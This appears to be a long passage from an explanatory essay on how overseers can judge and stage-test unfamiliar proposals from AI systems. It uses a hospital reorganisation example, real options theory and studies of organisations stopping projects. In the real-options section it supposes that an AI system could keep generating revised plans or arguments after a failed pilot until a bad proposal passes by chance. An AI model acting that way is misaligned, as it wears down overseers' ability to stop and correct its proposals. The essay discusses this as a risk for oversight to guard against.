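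Two games later, AlphaGo made strange moves that were mistakes. It replied badly to Lee's unexpected move 78. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70 per cent at that point and collapsed only around move 87. AlphaGo lost, and a spectator who had learned from move 37 to trust its odd moves would have been misled.

An overseer can't infer a system's error rate from one striking success, because people remember the success for having succeeded. Suppose two AI systems each make 100 surprising proposals, and 60 of the first system's proposals succeed but only two of the second's. Both systems can have a famous success, so the overseer needs to know about the failures as well to tell them apart.

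Failures are easy to collect in Go because a program can play thousands of games, each with a clear winner. The rules are also known exactly, so a program can work through possible continuations without making errors about what each move does to the board, whereas a hospital's simulator may be wrong about the effects of a change.

### Checking a proposal directly

Some proposals can be checked without forecasting. A formal proof, for example, is written in a language precise enough for a computer program to check whether each step follows from the previous ones and the basic assumptions. The program doesn't rely on examples of similar proofs, so it is as reliable for a very unusual proof as for a familiar one.

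In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and had a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day. That month, OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The checker settled whether the conclusions follow, so mathematicians did not need to estimate how often AI systems are right about such problems.

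A checker verifies only the statement it is given. People still have to judge whether the formal definitions match what mathematicians and physicists mean by the theory, and whether the statement answers the question they were asking. The Yang–Mills proof solves half of a famous prize problem, while the other half, about the "mass gap", remained open in late November. A checker also cannot assess how important a result is or who deserves credit for it. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the Existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) criticised it for not properly crediting the earlier human work it builds on.

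Parts of the hospital's proposal, such as the new rosters, allow the same kind of check. A program can compare the rosters with the legal limits on working hours as easily for 111 as for 100. If the rosters fail, the overseer can send the proposal back without debating how well the new system might work.

Passing such checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose the checks would expose a fault in half of bad proposals and in no good ones. Passing would then raise the probability of World A from 20 to 33 per cent. The hospital could also prove that if, for example, no more than 30 patients arrive each morning and each leaves within two days, nobody will ever have to wait for a bed. The proof would hold however far the proposal is from current practice, but somebody would still have to judge whether its assumptions about arrivals and departures are realistic.

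### Csaszar and Felin on AI and strategy

Most business decisions have no checker like Lean, and researchers disagree about whether AI can judge them. Felipe Csaszar and Teppo Felin took opposite sides in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a collection of essays by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026).

Csaszar argues that strategy depends on predicting which actions taken now will create more value later. AI systems can use more complex models than people, consider far more alternatives and combine more opinions. But they improve only if they get a clear signal of success, such as a win or loss at chess, and strategy has lacked one. Csaszar therefore wants researchers to make strategy verifiable. They could test AI systems on predicting the results of product launches or the stock market's reaction to announcements, ask experts to compare AI plans with human ones, and measure abilities such as causal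 reasoning. As early evidence, Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up programme.

Felin, who also took part in the earlier argument that nobody can list all the possibilities in an economy, replies that AI systems learn what was common in the past. Good strategy, Felin argues, often comes from one firm's own theory of how the future could be different. In Felin's thought experiment, a language model trained on everything written before 1633 rejects Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun. Felin also cites a study in which venture capitalists who adopted AI tools became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but invested less in the unusual companies that produced rare, very large successes.

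The forecasting studies support Csaszar where results are quick and measurable. Models predict the results of machine-learning experiments much better than chance, and they improve when given records of past results. Expert ratings, however, look like a poor substitute for results. Si and colleagues' reviewers also preferred the AI ideas at first, but that preference disappeared after the ideas were tested in experiments. The study of business plans collected only ratings, so it cannot show whether the investors were right. The stock market's reaction has the same weakness, since it is mainly investors' forecast of how a decision will turn out.

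Felin's broadest claim is that AI systems can only recombine patterns in their training data. McBride (2026) similarly argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that the design of language models prevents them from making scientific breakthroughs. The proofs of October 2026 contradict this, at least in mathematics, by showing that AI systems can find something new. But a checker could reject every faulty attempt at those proofs, so they don't show that AI systems can recognise a good new idea when nothing checks it.

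Felin's doubts are more reasonable on that narrower question, but the evidence does not clearly set AI systems apart from people. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found no truly invented component in them or in the human experts' solutions. Boudreau and colleagues' reviewers were all human, and they also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. Many learned people in 1633 reached the same conclusion about Galileo as the imaginary language model.

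Felin also cites a finding that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. An overseer should be careful about applying this to a hospital. A venture capitalist can back many companies, lose no more than the amount invested in each, and make up for the failures with one large success. The hospital has only one system of surgery, and could lose 0.40 by adopting the proposal but gain only 0.30. If its evaluators disagree sharply, the overseer should find out which interaction they disagree about, because a trial could then test it.

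The introduction to the journal issue containing the essays, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure. In a hospital, that probably means forecasts of patient numbers and small changes to rosters. An AI system could build an excellent record on such decisions, and managers might then trust it with a complete reorganisation, for which it has no record.

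## Can a distant proposal be tested in stages?

An overseer who cannot tell in advance whether a proposal will work can still commit to it gradually. The overseer can do this in several ways, which differ in what they reveal about a proposal whose parts interact.

| Way of staging | In the hospital | Can it distinguish World A from World B? |
|---|---|---|
| One component at a time | Morning admission, then pooled theatre time, then mobile nurses | Only at the last step |
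| The whole proposal on a small scale | 111 in one surgical specialty | Yes, if the specialty can really run 111 |
| Rising realism | Simulation, rehearsal without patients, pilot, whole hospital | Before the pilot, only if the simulation or rehearsal captures the interaction |
| Several proposals in parallel | 111 in one specialty, a rival plan in another | Yes, but with fewer staff and less attention for each plan |

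### One component at a time

If the hospital adds the changes one at a time, performance stays below current practice at every step before the last, with results between 0.35 and 0.55. An overseer who stops when performance drops will reject the proposal after the first change in both worlds. One who continues anyway will learn which world is real only after the whole hospital has adopted all three changes.

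Component trials work well when partial versions already bring gains, as they did in the steel mills. They can also work if the organisation temporarily ignores some of the harm the trials do. When Team New Zealand designed a yacht for the America's Cup, it first concentrated on the hull, using only simple keels and ignoring the mast and sails. Later it built a real yacht and adjusted everything together. *Dealing with Complexity* (Baumann and Siggelkow, 2015) simulates this approach with eight choices, each of whose contributions depends on all the others (N = 8, K = 7). Some simulated teams considered all eight choices from the start. Others began with one choice, judged changes only by that choice's own contribution, and added another choice each time they ran out of improvements.

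The gradual teams reached 87.6 per cent of the best possible performance on average, compared with 86.0 per cent for the others. But they examined about 51 configurations instead of 13, so they needed more time, and their advantage could disappear under time pressure. It also disappeared when they judged every change by its effect on the whole system, because ignoring the harm to other parts had allowed them to leave low peaks.

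Suppose the hospital's managers at first judge changes only by the average contribution of the theatre and admission choices. This average is 0.65 at 000, 0.66 with morning admission, and 0.68 when the hospital adds pooled theatre time. Pooled theatre time alone lowers it below 0.65. The managers therefore move to 101, although the nurses' contribution falls from 0.50 to 0.08 and overall performance falls to 0.48. They then include the nurses and make the best single change. In World A, this is to make the nurses mobile, which raises performance to 0.90. In World B, it is to undo pooled theatre time, and the next change returns the hospital to 000. The method gives the right answer in both worlds, but only after a period in which the wards work badly, and a hospital may not be willing to treat patients that way.

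Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, studied a related approach, in which a firm splits into two divisions that make their own decisions and later reunites them. When interactions among decisions were pervasive, this gave better long-term performance than either permanent centralisation or permanent division. Each division could leave a poor arrangement without the other's consent, and the reunited firm then coordinated the results. Dividing the firm reduced short-term performance, and the best time to reunite tended to come later as interactions increased. Even when the firm's problem split neatly into two parts, if each part was complex, the firm did better by temporarily dividing decisions across the natural boundary between them.

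Both simulations model organisations looking for a good configuration. The hospital's overseer already has a specific one to judge and can test it directly.

### The whole proposal on a small scale

A pilot of 111 in one specialty includes the three-way interaction that every component trial leaves out. If the specialty behaves like the whole hospital, its performance will differ clearly between the two worlds.

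The pilot has to run long enough for the difference to stand out from chance variation. A common rule gives the number of observations needed in each of two groups, one with the new practice and one with the old:

n ≈ 16 × variance / (effect)²

With this many observations, a real effect of the stated size has an 80 per cent chance of being statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. (The exact multiplier is about 15.7.) Suppose a specialty's performance has a standard deviation of 0.3 across operating days. To detect an effect of 0.1, the hospital needs 141 operating days in each group, or almost seven months at 21 operating days a month. An effect half as large would take four times as long.

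The hospital's proposal has much larger effects. The formula gives 16 days for the gain of 0.30 in World A and nine for the loss of 0.40 in World B, so a three-month pilot would be more than long enough. However, the formula assumes the days are independent. If two days in the same five-day week have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because a bad Monday leaves the beds full on Tuesday, the 141 days become about 254. The overseer should also spend the same months tracking a similar specialty that keeps the old practice, because a mild winter could otherwise be mistaken for the proposal's success.

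More days do not help if the pilot is running the wrong configuration. Suppose the other wards keep their old practice and lend nurses to the pilot on only a quarter of days. On the remaining days the specialty is running 101, which performs at 0.48. Its average would then be about 0.59 in World A and 0.41 in World B, both below the 0.60 of current practice. An overseer who asked only whether the pilot had beaten current practice would reject the proposal in both worlds. But if the hospital recorded which days the nurses were available, the overseer could average those days separately and get 0.90 in World A or 0.20 in World B. Better still, the hospital could choose a specialty with few links to the rest of the hospital, such as one with its own theatres and wards. The map of dependencies described earlier can help to find one.

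Early results may also be low because staff are still learning. Suppose that in World A the pilot starts 0.40 below its eventual level and the gap halves every month. Performance is 0.50 in the first month, 0.70 in the second and 0.80 in the third. An overseer who stopped after a month would reject a proposal that ends up at 0.90. But supporters of a bad proposal can always ask for more time. The overseer can limit this by fixing the length of the pilot in advance and checking the trend, since results should be improving if staff are still learning.

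Some effects appear only at full scale, and they can help or hurt a proposal. One specialty may find it easy to borrow nurses because no other specialty is borrowing them. If every specialty did so on the same busy day, there would be none to spare. Pooled theatre time may work better on a larger scale. When similar surgeons' demand for theatre time varies independently, pooling among four of them halves the relative variation, and pooling among sixteen reduces it to a quarter. A small pilot would show only part of that benefit.

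*Management of novel projects under conditions of high uncertainty* (De Meyer, Loch and Pich, 2006) describes Circored, a new process for turning iron ore into iron briquettes with hot hydrogen, which promised a cost advantage of about 10 per cent. It had worked in a laboratory-scale prototype. The companies building the first full-scale plant drew up detailed lists of risks, and the first phase of the start-up, at reduced pressure and temperature, went very well in February 1999. Then, for more than a year, each time the engineers solved one problem, another appeared further along the process. Most of the problems were not on the lists, and the listed ones hardly occurred. Every repair took days, because the engineers first had to cool the plant and remove the explosive hydrogen.

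The companies replaced the project's leaders in spring 2000, and the plant reached successful operation in March 2001, which competing technologies never did. The prototype had therefore correctly shown that the process could work, but it had revealed little about what making it work would take. An overseer who judged the full plant by its first year would also have been wrong.

### Rising realism

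Circored went from a laboratory to a factory in one large step. An organisation can add stages in between, each including something the previous one left out. The hospital could simulate the new schedule on a computer, then rehearse a morning with staff and no patients, then run the pilot, and finally extend the schedule to all surgery. In software, the equivalent of the rehearsal is a sandbox, a closed copy of the system where mistakes have no outside effects.

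The cheap early stages are useful mainly for rejecting bad proposals. As with the direct checks described earlier, one pass is weak evidence, but several together can be stronger. If each stage would expose the fault in World B half the time, and the proposal would always pass in World A, three passes would raise the probability of World A from 20 to 67 per cent, which is enough for adoption. But if the simulation and the rehearsal both rely on the assumption that nurses work equally well on every ward, passing the second adds little to passing the first.

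Google tested a proposal from an AI system in simulation before deploying it. AlphaEvolve, developed by Google DeepMind, uses language models to write and revise programs, which other software scores. It produced a rule for Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule addresses what the technology news site VentureBeat calls "stranded resources", such as processor capacity that no job can use because the machine has run out of memory. Another VentureBeat article reports that the developers scored candidate rules in a simulator of the data centres, built on records of past workloads. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the chosen rule had been in use for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

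A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had gone from pilot testing to being a core part of the company's infrastructure. The system had also proposed a circuit design for Google's AI chips that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called counterintuitive, and Google built it into the next generation of chips.

These cases show that an organisation can safely adopt unfamiliar proposals from an AI system when the early stages are realistic. Scheduling suits this approach because a machine has the same amount of memory under any rule, and the company has detailed records of the jobs and can measure the result continuously. Engineers can also read the new rule's code, and could presumably switch back to the old rule if the new one failed. The hospital has comparable records for beds and theatres, but a simulator of its staff needs the kind of validation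 discussed earlier, and a reorganisation is harder to undo than a change in code.

### Several proposals in parallel

An overseer can test several proposals and keep the best, instead of testing one more and more realistically. If the hospital had three unrelated reorganisation plans, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 49 per cent. Research on computer search also suggests that harder problems justify more parallel attempts, because any one attempt is more likely to get stuck.

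Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, found an exception. They simulated projects as local search on a rugged landscape and compared parallel trials with trial and error, in which a team follows one approach and changes it as it learns. Trial and error was the better strategy when important factors were unknown to the team at the start and the team could not test its solutions in a realistic environment. As complexity increased, the best number of parallel trials rose if there were no unknown factors, but could fall if there were.

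The reason is that an unknown factor makes trials more misleading when choices interact. If the choices are independent, a factor that differs between the trials and real use shifts every result by the same amount, so the best proposal in the trials is still the best in use. With N = 20 and K = 4, each such factor affects an average of five of the 20 contributions. By the formula for distance given earlier, the correlation between a proposal's trial result and its real performance is about 0.75 with one unknown factor and 0.40 with three. At the maximum K it is zero, so choosing by trial results is no better than choosing at random. An AI system that scores thousands of plans in a simulator is running parallel trials of this kind, and scoring more plans does not make up for the factors the simulator leaves out.

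Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, tested these ideas on 58 startups in Shanghai. Ordinary risk planning was sufficient when both complexity and unforeseeable uncertainty were low, and trial and error had the most potential when unforeseeable uncertainty was high. When both were high, parallel trials did better, provided the company could wait to choose until it saw how each performed in the market. The sample is small for so many comparisons, but the condition that results be realistic agrees with the simulation.

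Cost also limits how many approaches a team can test at once. De Meyer and colleagues point out that Boeing could not sensibly build several rival prototypes of the 777, and even sold the first one to fly as a commercial aircraft. They advise teams that face unknown factors to learn from one approach until they understand the situation better, and only then to try several. One company they studied, the German startup Ihrpreis.de, began with consumer auctions in 1999 and by 2001 had found a more promising product in a ticket search engine for travel agents. An investor complained that this was not the business they had paid for. The company still failed when the travel business shrank, but it returned half of the investors' money.

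For the hospital, this favours a single pilot of 111 that managers can adjust as they discover problems. If they later compare several plans, the plans should not all come from the same source. *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) analysed more than 760 runs of systems that, like AlphaEvolve, combine language models with automatic scoring. A mixture of models can get past barriers that stop a single model, but an extra model helps only if it reaches solutions that the others miss. The paper also found that no search method could make progress when every invalid solution scored zero, however close it came to working. An overseer should likewise measure how well each pilot performs instead of recording only whether it passed.

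### When early bad luck is final

Staging lets the overseer stop early, which creates a bias against proposals that do badly in early trials by chance. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too. If an organisation adopts a bad proposal after a lucky trial, later experience will correct the mistake, but if it rejects a good one after an unlucky trial, it collects no more data and never learns that it was wrong.

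Suppose current practice performs at 0.60 and the error in a pilot's result has a standard deviation of 0.10. A proposal that would really perform at 0.65 has a 31 per cent chance of scoring below 0.60 in the pilot and being wrongly rejected. A proposal that would really perform at 0.55 has the same chance of scoring above 0.60 and being wrongly adopted. The two mistakes are equally common at first, but only the wrongly adopted proposals go on producing evidence, so after some years the organisation will have dropped most of those without reconsidering the ones it wrongly rejected.

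The bias is worse for risky and novel proposals. If the standard deviation in the example is 0.20 instead of 0.10, the chance of rejecting the better proposal rises to 40 per cent. An organisation can therefore look averse to risk and change even if nobody in it dislikes either. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell later extended the theory to organisations that try a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. They collect less evidence on the options they underrate, so they correct those mistakes more slowly.

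The overseer can reduce the bias by giving rejected proposals a second pilot. If the hospital adopted a proposal when either of two independent pilots succeeded, it would wrongly reject the one worth 0.65 only about 10 per cent of the time. It would also adopt the one worth 0.55 about 52 per cent of the time, so this policy makes sense only where the hospital can reverse an adoption without much difficulty. Denrell and March find more generally that slower or less precise learning protects good proposals from early bad luck but also keeps organisations using poor ones for longer.

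*Cautious Exploitation* examined how fast an organisation should learn from noisy results. In each of 100 periods, a simulated organisation picks one of 100 alternatives, which then succeeds or fails. Each alternative has its own fixed probability of success, which the organisation initially believes is 0.5. After a success, it moves its belief about that alternative part of the way towards 1, and after a failure, part of the way towards 0.

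The best policy tested was to move beliefs only a tenth of the way towards each new result and always pick the alternative that currently looked best. It earned about 21 per cent less than an organisation that knew the best alternative from the start. The worst policy combined the same slow learning with frequent random exploration, and it earned about 44 per cent less. With very fast learning, the loss was about 32 per cent however much the organisation explored.

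The slow learner did well because it stayed with good alternatives. After three successes in a row, its belief in an alternative is 0.64, and it takes three failures in a row to push that below the 0.5 it assigns to an untried one. An organisation that believes only its latest result abandons an alternative after one failure. The slow learner tried seven or eight of the 100 alternatives, and the best one it found was typically around the 90th percentile, but it almost never gave up an alternative in the top tenth. When results contained no noise, so that one trial revealed an alternative's true value, fast learning with moderate exploration was better.

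But slow learning does not remove the hot stove effect. If an alternative fails on its first trial, the slow learner's belief in it falls to 0.45. More than 90 untried alternatives still stand at 0.5, so in practice the learner never tries the failed one again. This suggests that an overseer should make the first pilot long enough that one bad month cannot decide it, and then be patient with a proposal that has already done well. The simulation does not include trials that do lasting damage, so it gives no reason to be patient with results like those in World B.

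### When an AI system chooses the trials

An AI system could also decide which trials to run. It would have to choose repeatedly between testing something new and re-testing something that looked good. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, used a simulation to measure how five language models make this choice. Each model had 60 measurements, in rounds of four, to find the best of 160,000 candidates. The measurements were noisy, and about 15 per cent failed to return a result. Most candidates did not work at all, and the simulation rejected requests to measure them.

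One set of candidates came from an NK landscape with four positions, 20 settings for each and K = 1. Others came from real measurements of proteins, including GB1, with names disguised so the models could not answer from memory. The table compares the models with a simple fixed rule that re-tests its best candidate a set number of times each round and otherwise tries that candidate's neighbours. The highest possible score is 8.76 on both landscapes.

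| | Share of measurements spent on re-tests (NK) | True value of final choice (NK) | True value of final choice (GB1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

On the NK landscape, every model chose a worse candidate than the simple rule did. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Karim and Keon set its number of re-tests afterwards to the value that worked best. But DeepSeek V3.1 clearly tried too few candidates, measuring only 2.4 different ones on average on GB1. Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly re-tested too little, and in 78 per cent of its NK searches it had measured its final choice only once.

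The models that re-tested too much had run short of new candidates. Giving them a list of ten untried candidates sharply reduced their re-testing and, on GB1, improved the final choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three points. Showing them a summary of their own results or an explanation of how the landscape worked made almost no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices were harder to improve. When Karim and Keon replayed its searches and used the last round to re-test its leading candidates, they recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing the wrong candidate. They suggest that re-testing has to continue throughout a search.

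The models had no tools and no memory except a record of their results, and newer models may do better. But an overseer can easily check how any AI system divides its trials between new candidates and re-tests. The right share of re-tests depends on how close together the best candidates are relative to the noise. On the NK landscape, the ten best were within a third of a noise standard deviation of each other, so one measurement could easily put them in the wrong order. On GB1, they were spread over about three standard deviations, and re-testing began to help only when the noise was about eight times as large.

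The hospital's two worlds differ by much more than the noise in a three-month pilot, so an AI system that proposed repeating a well-run pilot of 111 several times would be wasting trials. If the same system proposed testing which of two rosters is better when they differ by only 0.02, the sample-size rule would require about 3,500 operating days for each roster, so the hospital should just pick one.

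## What is a staged trial worth, and when does the option to stop fail?

A trial is worth paying for only if its result could change the overseer's decision. Real options theory measures that worth by analogy with a call option, which gives an investor the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. If the share is then worth more than that price, the investor buys it and gains the difference. Otherwise, the investor lets the option expire and loses only what it cost.

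A real option works the same way, with a factory, a drug or a reorganisation in place of the share. *Real Real Options* (Posen, Leiblein and Chen, 2014) gives the example of a company that tries a product in a test market before deciding on a national launch. The cost of the test is the price of the option. If the test goes badly, the company loses that amount but avoids the much larger cost of a failed launch.

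### What the hospital's pilot is worth

The hospital would gain 0.30 a year in World A and lose 0.40 a year in World B. Suppose it would keep a successful reorganisation for ten years and would need three years to recognise and undo a failed one. The total gain is then 3.0 and the total loss 1.2, which we can rescale to 100 and 40 to make the arithmetic easier. The probability of World A is still 20 per cent.

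Adopting the proposal outright is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40 = −12, so an overseer deciding immediately should reject it. Suppose the hospital can first run a pilot that costs 3. In the pilot, 80 per cent of good proposals and 10 per cent of bad ones pass, and the hospital adopts the proposal only if it passes.

| World | Pilot result | Probability | Decision | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
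| A | Pass | 16% | Adopt | +100 |
| A | Fail | 4% | Stop | 0 |
| B | Pass | 8% | Adopt | −40 |
| B | Fail | 72% | Stop | 0 |

The expected result is 16 − 3.2 = 12.8, or 9.8 after the cost of the pilot. The overseer should reject this proposal without the option to stop, but the option makes it worth pursuing, even though 76 per cent of such pilots end with a decision to stop. A hospital that runs many pilots of risky proposals and adopts nearly all of them is probably not using the option.

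An uninformative pilot passes good and bad proposals equally often. The probability of World A stays at 20 per cent whatever the result, so the overseer still rejects the proposal and the hospital has lost 3 by running the pilot. If the pilot is informative but nobody is willing to stop after a failure, the hospital loses 3 on the pilot and then adopts a proposal worth −12, for a total of −15, which is worse than adopting it without a pilot.

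We can also work out how informative a pass has to be. Let a be the probability that a good proposal passes and b the probability that a bad one does. Going on after a pass is worthwhile if:

0.2 × a × 100 > 0.8 × b × 40, or a/b > 1.6

A pass must therefore be at least 1.6 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, and in the example it is eight times as likely. A pilot that meets this condition may still not be worth its cost. If the pilot passed 60 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, a pass would be twice as likely for a good proposal, but it would add only 12 − 9.6 = 2.4, which is less than the 3 it costs.

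Organisations may also stop after some failed pilots but not others. If the hospital goes ahead after a share f of failed pilots, the pilot is worth 9.8 − 24.8f, which falls to zero when f is about 40 per cent. An overseer who expects to give in to pressure more often than that would do better to reject the proposal at the start.

### Why organisations may be unable to stop

In 2004, Adner and Levinthal, in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argued that many business projects which look like options are not, because the firm has no clear point at which to abandon them. Their argument runs as follows:

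1. Spending money in stages creates an option only if the firm can stop between stages. Otherwise it has just replaced one large payment with several small ones.
2. An investor in shares knows when to stop. The market shows what the share is worth, the investor cannot change that value, and the option has an expiry date.
3. A firm that explores a new technology or market changes the project as it goes, and often discovers uses or customers that nobody had in mind at the start.
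4. A bad result therefore counts only against one version of the project, with one group of customers, one budget and one deadline. It cannot rule out success with more time or a different goal. Adner and Levinthal call this the "impossibility of proving failure".
5. The people involved disagree about when to give up. Executives with many projects can easily drop one, but the managers of that project may have staked their careers on it.
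6. Projects therefore continue for too long, and any valuation that assumed the firm would stop in time is too high.

Adner and Levinthal heard from managers at one high-technology firm about a "death row" of projects that survived even after the firm had formally recognised it should end them. They suggest that firms set milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow range of permitted markets in advance. But a firm that does this may ignore valuable discoveries because they do not fit the original plan. Real options therefore suit well-specified investments, such as a foreign factory or a licence, better than open-ended development of new technology.

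The argument depends most on the fourth premise. A bad result can count against a project whose goal is fixed, and the remaining problems are ordinary ones of incentives and willpower. But if the goal can change, even an honest manager with no career at stake could find a reason to continue.

### The reply and the answer

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a reply in the same journal issue, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow argue that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also delay a project, change its scale or redirect it. For example, a power company can pay extra for a plant that burns several fuels and switch when prices change. The plant has option value even if the company never considers closing it.

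They also objected that fixed criteria ignore learning. In their example, a company sends a ship up an unknown river to look for gold. The captain finds the gold much closer to the coast than expected, so the company builds a railway instead of relying on boats. A rule written before the voyage could not have allowed for this. In their view, the blurred boundaries between stages, which trouble Adner and Levinthal, help the firm learn.

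McGrath and colleagues agree that firms often continue with failing projects, but they blame poor management rather than the theory. They list other ways to make stopping easier, such as separating the people who start projects from those who evaluate them, announcing spending limits publicly and making failure less threatening. Their example is a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. After McGrath worked with the team, it decided to start with small markets where customers would pay for the existing technology. The company later closed the separate venture and folded the project into another business, which was easier because it had spent less. This is a single case reported by a participant, but it shows how staging can lower the cost of changing course.

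Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, answered that their critics had treated a strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation. Investing to gain access to a known set of follow-up projects differs from experimenting in a way that uncovers new ones. A firm that abandons projects efficiently has to give up some of those discoveries, however well it is managed.

Adner and Levinthal have the stronger case on valuation. If an organisation is likely to keep going after a failed pilot, the overseer has to account for that when valuing the pilot, whether the cause is bad management or an open-ended goal. McGrath and colleagues are right that a failed pilot can teach something useful. But a new plan based on those lessons needs its own justification, because the evidence that supported the old plan may not support the new one.

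The hospital's proposal is well specified, so its overseer can say in advance what failure would look like. An AI system could weaken this advantage, because it can produce a revised plan or a new argument within minutes of a failed pilot. This is an inference, since neither side of the debate was writing about AI. After one failure, the probability of World A is only 5.3 per cent. Repeating the same pilot would then be worth −2.6, even if its errors were independent of those in the first. A revised plan justifies a new pilot only if the revision raises the probability of success above about 8.3 per cent, for example by correcting a specific fault that the pilot exposed. Without such a rule, a bad proposal can be retried until it passes by chance. Over ten independent pilots, it has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least one.

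### Options with noisy results

In the standard theory, more uncertainty makes an option more valuable. Suppose the hospital's proposal could gain 200 or lose 65, instead of gaining 100 or losing 40. Adopting it outright would still be worth −12, but the same pilot would be worth 23.8 instead of 9.8, because the hospital could benefit from the larger gain and avoid most of the larger losses by stopping.

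Posen and colleagues point out that the value of the option to stop depends on being able to tell how the project has turned out. They distinguish uncertainty about a project's future value from uncertainty about its current value. A drug company that finishes a large clinical trial has data on the drug's benefits and side effects, but still has to judge what they mean for profits. An investor in shares can simply look up the current price.

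In their model, the firm sees the project's true value plus a random error, and moves its old belief a fraction α of the way towards this result. This is the earlier rule for adjusting an evaluator's score, applied to logarithms of value, and the best α is again the reliability r. A firm that uses α = 1 replaces its old belief with the result. The firm goes ahead if it believes the project is worth more than it costs.

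The table applies this model to a project that is now worth 1 and would cost 1.28 to carry out, as in Posen and colleagues' simulations. The logarithm of its future value has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table's figures are calculated from the model's formulas, not taken from the paper.

| Size of the error compared with the project's own uncertainty | Value of the option with the best α | Value if the firm takes results at face value |
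|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| Half | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Equal | 0.056 | 0.047 |
| Double | 0.017 | −0.018 |

As errors grow, the option to stop loses most of its value even for a firm that allows for them correctly. A firm that doesn't allow for them eventually does worse than it would without the option, because it carries out too many bad projects.

In Posen and colleagues' simulations, firms lost more by wrongly stopping good projects than by wrongly continuing bad ones. Firms that gave new results too little weight missed still more good projects. This finding does not conflict with Adner and Levinthal's concern about projects that never end, since the simulated firms had no sunk costs, careers or internal politics. An overseer has to guard against both stopping good projects and continuing bad ones.

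The published version, *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* (2018), concludes that greater uncertainty can lower the value of an option, and that committing to a course can be better than staying flexible. In the hospital example, if World A had a probability of 50 per cent, adopting the proposal outright would be worth 30. An overseer who first ran the weak pilot, which passes 60 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, and obeyed its result would get only 21, because rejecting good proposals would lose more value than rejecting bad ones would save.

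### Do organisations stop in practice?

Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, used interviews and records of investments from 1989 to 2004 to study how American venture capital firms decided whether to keep funding young companies. The more rounds a firm had taken part in, the less likely it became to end an investment, although the evidence showed expected returns falling from round to round. These firms ought to be good at stopping, because they fund companies in rounds, can refuse to take part in the next one, and make money by choosing well.

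The falling returns count against the harmless explanation that weak companies drop out early, so that those in later rounds deserve more patience. Guler instead points to politics within the firms and pressure from their co-investors and the investors in their funds. Safeguards against one person's bias, such as group decisions, can create such pressure. Rita McGrath later called the result "sobering" for those, herself included, who had advised companies to shut down failing projects ruthlessly.

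Even unbiased managers can also find it difficult to stop. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes "rational escalation" when a firm has already spent money it cannot recover. Suppose a project will bring in 40 if finished, and managers expect this to cost 30. After spending the 30, they learn that they need another 30. Continuing makes sense because the remaining cost is still below 40. If the same thing happens again, the firm will have spent 90 to gain 40, although each decision looked right at the time. A limit on total spending would prevent this, but it would sometimes risk stopping a project just before it succeeds.

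Klingebiel and Adner (2015), in *Real Options Logic Revisited*, tested whether firms that treat product development as a set of options sell more new products. They measured whether firms funded projects in sequence, committed little at first, and moved resources between projects. Firms that funded projects in sequence had higher sales of new products. Neither low initial commitment nor moving resources had a significant effect on its own, but firms that did both or neither performed significantly better than firms that did only one. A small first investment seems to help a firm that is prepared to redirect its resources. After allowing for this match and for sequencing, they found no significant further benefit from using all three practices together.

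How well options reasoning works may also depend on the firm using it. Kaufmann, Kock and Gemünden (2021), in *Strategic and cultural contexts of real options reasoning in innovation portfolios*, surveyed decision makers and project managers responsible for 137 sets of innovation projects. Options reasoning was associated with more innovative projects, and more innovative sets of projects were more successful. But options reasoning contributed to success in this way only in firms with a strong appetite for new and risky ventures.

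Andries and Hünermund analysed 2,790 German firms in *Firm-level Effects of Staged Investments in Innovation*. They argue that plentiful resources make managers too optimistic and make it harder for them to move money out of disappointing projects, even when funding comes in stages. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (2021), based on a European survey, found that firms that drop projects during development run more projects and have more varied activities than firms that don't. Having somewhere else to put the money and staff probably makes it easier to stop, an advantage that a hospital with a single large reorganisation plan lacks.

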